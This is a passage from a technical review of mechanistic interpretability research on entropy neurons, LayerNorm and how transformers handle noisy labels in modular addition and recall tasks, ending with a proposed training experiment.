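Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the mechanism by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 models. They replaced its variable divisor with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each step. Ablating any of the three strongest entropy neurons increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

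This is strong evidence that these neurons work through LayerNorm. Fine-tuning with LayerNorm in place also weakened their effect but did not eliminate it. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with an average entropy of 2.53 nats instead of 2.86. Its calibration error rose to 0.034 from probably 0.019 (the paper prints 0.0019, which is outside its own interval of 0.018 to 0.020). Baroni and colleagues think overconfidence increased too much for the loss of entropy neurons alone to explain.

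Entropy neurons do not need large output weights. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, found neurons in Llama-3-8B that write mostly to the null space but have smaller output weights than other neurons. They therefore selected entropy neurons by their small, uniform effect on the logits and by the share of their output that falls in the null space.

They then gave models false statements to copy, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese", followed by the same sentence with the last word missing. In Phi-1.5, they ablated 12 entropy neurons, fewer than 0.2% of the neurons in the last layer:

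| Original answer | Switched to the false statement, entropy neurons ablated | Same, random neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The fact the model had learned | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Something else | 2.5% | 0.3% |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. The effect is real but small, and it comes mostly from prompts where the model had given neither the learned fact nor the false statement. Ablating these neurons changed answers more than about 91% of random ablations did in Mistral-7B and about 92.5% in Pythia-1.4B, so the evidence is weaker for these two models than for the others.

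The switches also show that the neurons do more than rescale all the logits equally. The models always output the highest-ranked token, and equal rescaling can't change which token that is. The neurons must have directly affected the logits, or rescaling must have changed the balance between the logits and the fixed offsets that the models add after LayerNorm.

In a third study, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Hongzhe Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from the models they are built on. This group, which is not the one behind *Reason to Rote*, found nearly the same entropy neurons before and after the further training, with similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain the difference. But the comparison covered only which neurons met the criteria and how large their weights were. The same neurons could be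 more or less active after further training, and an ablation would be needed to rule that out.

### Whether noisy arithmetic calls for such neurons

These studies all examined pretrained language models, so they do not show whether a network trained on an exact task with wrong labels would develop entropy neurons. There are reasons to expect that modular addition with a uniform noise rate would not produce them.

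If the noise is uniform and the network can't store the wrong labels, the best confidence is the same for every pair. The network can reach it with smaller output weights, which weight decay already encourages. An entropy neuron that was equally active on every pair would have the same effect but would need additional weights. In language models, the best confidence changes from one token to the next, so an entropy neuron is useful enough to justify the additional weights.

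The standard two-layer networks also lack the mechanism. Their logits are a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, and no later step such as LayerNorm rescales them. A neuron with near-zero output weights has almost no effect, and one that adds the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Finding no entropy neurons in such a network would therefore be weak evidence about how networks respond to wrong labels. The two-layer networks that Doshi and colleagues trained with LayerNorm could in principle use the mechanism, but the noise rate was uniform, so it would have been of little benefit.

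A two-layer network could still contain neurons that lower confidence in another way. In the cosine solution, a neuron whose output phase is half a turn from the sum of its input phases would lower the right answer's score on every pair. Deleting it would make the network more confident and usually leave the answer unchanged. However, weakening the neurons that compute the rule would also lower confidence, and with smaller weights, so weight decay should eliminate such a neuron. Liu and Lu found that the phases still roughly follow the sum rule when labels are noisy, so at most a few neurons could be of this kind.

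Token-frequency neurons are even less likely. Every answer occurs equally often in the complete table for modular addition, and symmetric noise does not favour any answer, so the network has no unequal frequencies to fall back on apart from chance differences in the training sample.

### Suppressing the true answer is not hedging

Networks that memorize wrong labels contain neurons that help lower the score of the true answer. In the addition task from *Reason to Rote*, one neuron supported the true answer until memorization nearly switched it off for a single corrupted sum. The lower score can look like hedging if we measure only the probability of the true answer.

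In the earlier example, the pair (60, 50) modulo 97 has true answer 13 and corrupted label 80. For illustration, we assume the rule gives 13 a logit of 10 and every other answer a logit of 0. The table shows what happens when the network changes these logits in different ways.

| Change | Logit for 13 | Logit for 80 | Top answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 13, at 99.6% | 0.05 |
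| All logits halved, on every pair | 5 | 0 | 13, at 61% | 2.46 |
| 13 lowered, on this pair only | 5 | 0 | 13, at 61% | 2.46 |
| 13 lowered and 80 raised, on this pair only | 5 | 10 | 80, at 98.9% | 0.09 |

The second and third rows are identical, so we can't tell from one pair whether a network is hedging or has suppressed one answer. We can distinguish the two on other pairs, where only hedging lowers confidence.

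In the last row, the memorized case, the network gives the true answer a probability of less than 1% but is almost as confident as before. If we undo the suppression and leave the logit for 80 raised, both answers have a logit of 10 and the entropy rises from 0.09 to 0.72 nats. Suppressing the true answer therefore makes the network more confident in its stored label. An entropy neuron has the opposite effect, because removing it lowers the entropy on inputs where it is active.

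BatchNorm scales memorizing neurons by smaller factors, which weakens the stored labels and can change the answer on corrupted pairs. But each factor is the same for every input, so it doesn't depend on how uncertain the answer is.

### A noise word that the network stores separately

The closest positive case comes from a task in which the noise is always the same symbol. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of 256 characters. One character is the trigger. In each sequence, the character after the trigger is either that sequence's target or the noise symbol, with equal probability. The sequence ends with the trigger, and the network must predict the next character.

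The noise symbol is the same in every sequence, but the target varies, so the network has to look back through the text to find it. Nothing in the sequence reveals which of the two will come next, so the best prediction gives each a probability of 0.5.

The trained network gave the noise symbol close to that probability. When Chen and colleagues deleted the second feed-forward (MLP) layer, the network gave the target a probability of about 0.98, so that layer had been supplying the noise. The target came from the second layer's attention heads, which had learned to attend only to places where the target, rather than the noise symbol, followed the trigger.

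The network learned the noise symbol within a few steps and the target later. Chen and colleagues explain this order with a simplified one-layer model. After one training step, the feed-forward layer has a clear signal that the noise symbol follows the trigger. The corresponding signal in the attention layer is weaker by a factor of the vocabulary size, so it takes many more examples to stand out from random variation.

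The separation can also occur without a feed-forward layer. In a model with only attention, the noise ended up in a small part of one weight matrix, and the researchers could remove it by deleting that matrix's weakest component.

They also tried a milder form of this intervention on pretrained models, keeping only the strongest components of some feed-forward weights. After "Madrid is located in", the full Pythia-1B model gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. The reduced model gave "the" 0.03 and "Spain" 0.30. "The" is a good next word here, so this is not an example of removing noise. On school mathematics problems, the same method raised Phi-3's accuracy from 56.0% to 66.1% when the prompt contained one worked example. With the usual eight examples, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.7% to 82.3%.

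The second feed-forward layer in the recall task lowers the network's confidence in the right answer, and deleting the layer restores that confidence. Unlike an entropy neuron, the layer works by promoting one particular wrong answer, the noise symbol. If the noise symbol were more common than the right answer, the layer would change the network's top answer as well. The model's equations also contain no normalization layer, which entropy neurons need to work.

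This solution doesn't work for symmetric noise in modular addition. A layer can promote a fixed noise symbol whatever the right answer is. But to promote all 112 wrong answers modulo 113, it would need information about which answer is right, because promoting all 113 equally doesn't change the output probabilities. To hedge against the noise, the network would have to use the addition rule or shrink all the logits together.

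### How the best model divides the work

Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, proved that one layer is enough to reach the best possible loss on a slightly modified version of the recall task. If the noise symbol appears with probability $\alpha$, the best loss is

$$-\alpha\ln\alpha-(1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$$

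which is 0.69 nats at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.50 nats at either 0.2 or 0.8.

In their construction, attention gives the target a logit that grows during training. The feed-forward layer reads how strongly attention supports the target and gives the noise symbol the same logit plus a constant:

$$\gamma=\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha=0.5$ the constant is 0, so the two logits are equal. At $\alpha=0.8$ it is about 1.39, which makes the noise symbol four times as likely as the target. All other logits keep decreasing relative to these two, so the probabilities of the noise symbol and the target approach $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$.

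The target's logit varies between sequences with the number of times the target follows the trigger, so a fixed logit for the noise symbol could not stay at the right distance from it. The feed-forward layer therefore has to receive the output of attention. In the experiments on noisy data, six of 13 model variants failed to reach the best loss, and five of these had a feed-forward layer that could not receive that output.

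The proof covers a model whose weights have a prescribed form. The researchers estimate the constant by counting how often the noise symbol occurs in the training data, and gradient descent then trains only the strength of attention. This model also handles targets that were absent from its training data. Several models with unrestricted weights also reached the best loss, but none handled new targets. The theory shows that dividing the work between attention and the feed-forward layer can be optimal, while the evidence that ordinary training produces such a division comes from experiments by Chen and colleagues.

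The noise rate in this task is again the same for every sequence, so a single constant is enough. A stronger test for entropy neurons would need a noise rate that depends on the input.

### A proposed experiment

The test could use a small transformer with a final LayerNorm, trained on addition modulo 113 with three kinds of noise. The average noise rate would be about 30% in each case.

| Training labels | Best confidence on unseen pairs | Use for an entropy neuron |
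|---|---|---|
| Fixed wrong labels | Approaches 100% if the network stores them all | None once it has stored them |
| Redrawn at every pass, 30% noise for all pairs | 70% | Little, since smaller output weights are enough |
| Redrawn at every pass, 10% noise if the first number is even and 50% if it is odd | 90% or 50% | Lowering confidence when the first number is odd |

Redrawn noise would require picking both the corrupted pairs and their labels again at every pass. A fourth network, trained on clean labels, would show which neurons appear without noise.

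In the third condition, the best logit gap is 6.92 for even first numbers and 4.72 for odd ones. An entropy neuron could produce this difference by adding, for odd numbers only, a component about as long as the rest of the list. This would reduce the loss only modestly, because a network that was 70% confident on every pair would have a loss only about 0.10 nats above the best possible. If no entropy neurons appeared, the experiment would be worth repeating with a larger difference between the two noise rates.

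The network's width could also give it a null space from the start, meaning a set of directions that don't affect any logit. If the final vector has 128 numbers, the unembedding maps them to only 113 logits, so at least 15 independent directions have no effect. GPT-2 had to learn its null space because it has far more tokens than dimensions.

After training, a researcher would ablate each neuron in the last MLP layer and measure accuracy and entropy on unseen pairs, separately for even and odd first numbers. Repeating each ablation with LayerNorm's divisor held constant would show how much of the effect passes through LayerNorm. Ablating an entropy neuron should barely change accuracy, and most of its effect on entropy should disappear when the divisor is held constant. In the network with fixed labels, the memorizing neurons would be those whose ablation reduces recall of the wrong labels.

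The ablations should include setting each neuron's activation to zero as well as replacing it with its average. Replacement with the average, the test used on language models, has no effect on an activation that never varies, so it would miss a neuron that lowered confidence equally on every pair. Uniform noise would require only this kind of neuron.

Testing copies of the network saved during training would also help, because any neurons that help lower its confidence before it has memorized its fixed labels might disappear by the end.

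If entropy neurons appeared only in the third network, the result would suggest that networks develop them when the right level of confidence varies, and that wrong labels alone are not enough. If they appeared in none of the networks, the interpretation would depend on the third network's output probabilities. Confidence near 70% on all pairs would mean that it had not learned the difference between the two noise rates. Confidence near 90% at one noise rate and 50% at the other would mean that it varied its confidence without entropy neurons. For example, it could represent odd first numbers with weaker waves, so that the neurons computing the rule produced a smaller logit gap and no separate neuron was needed to lower confidence.
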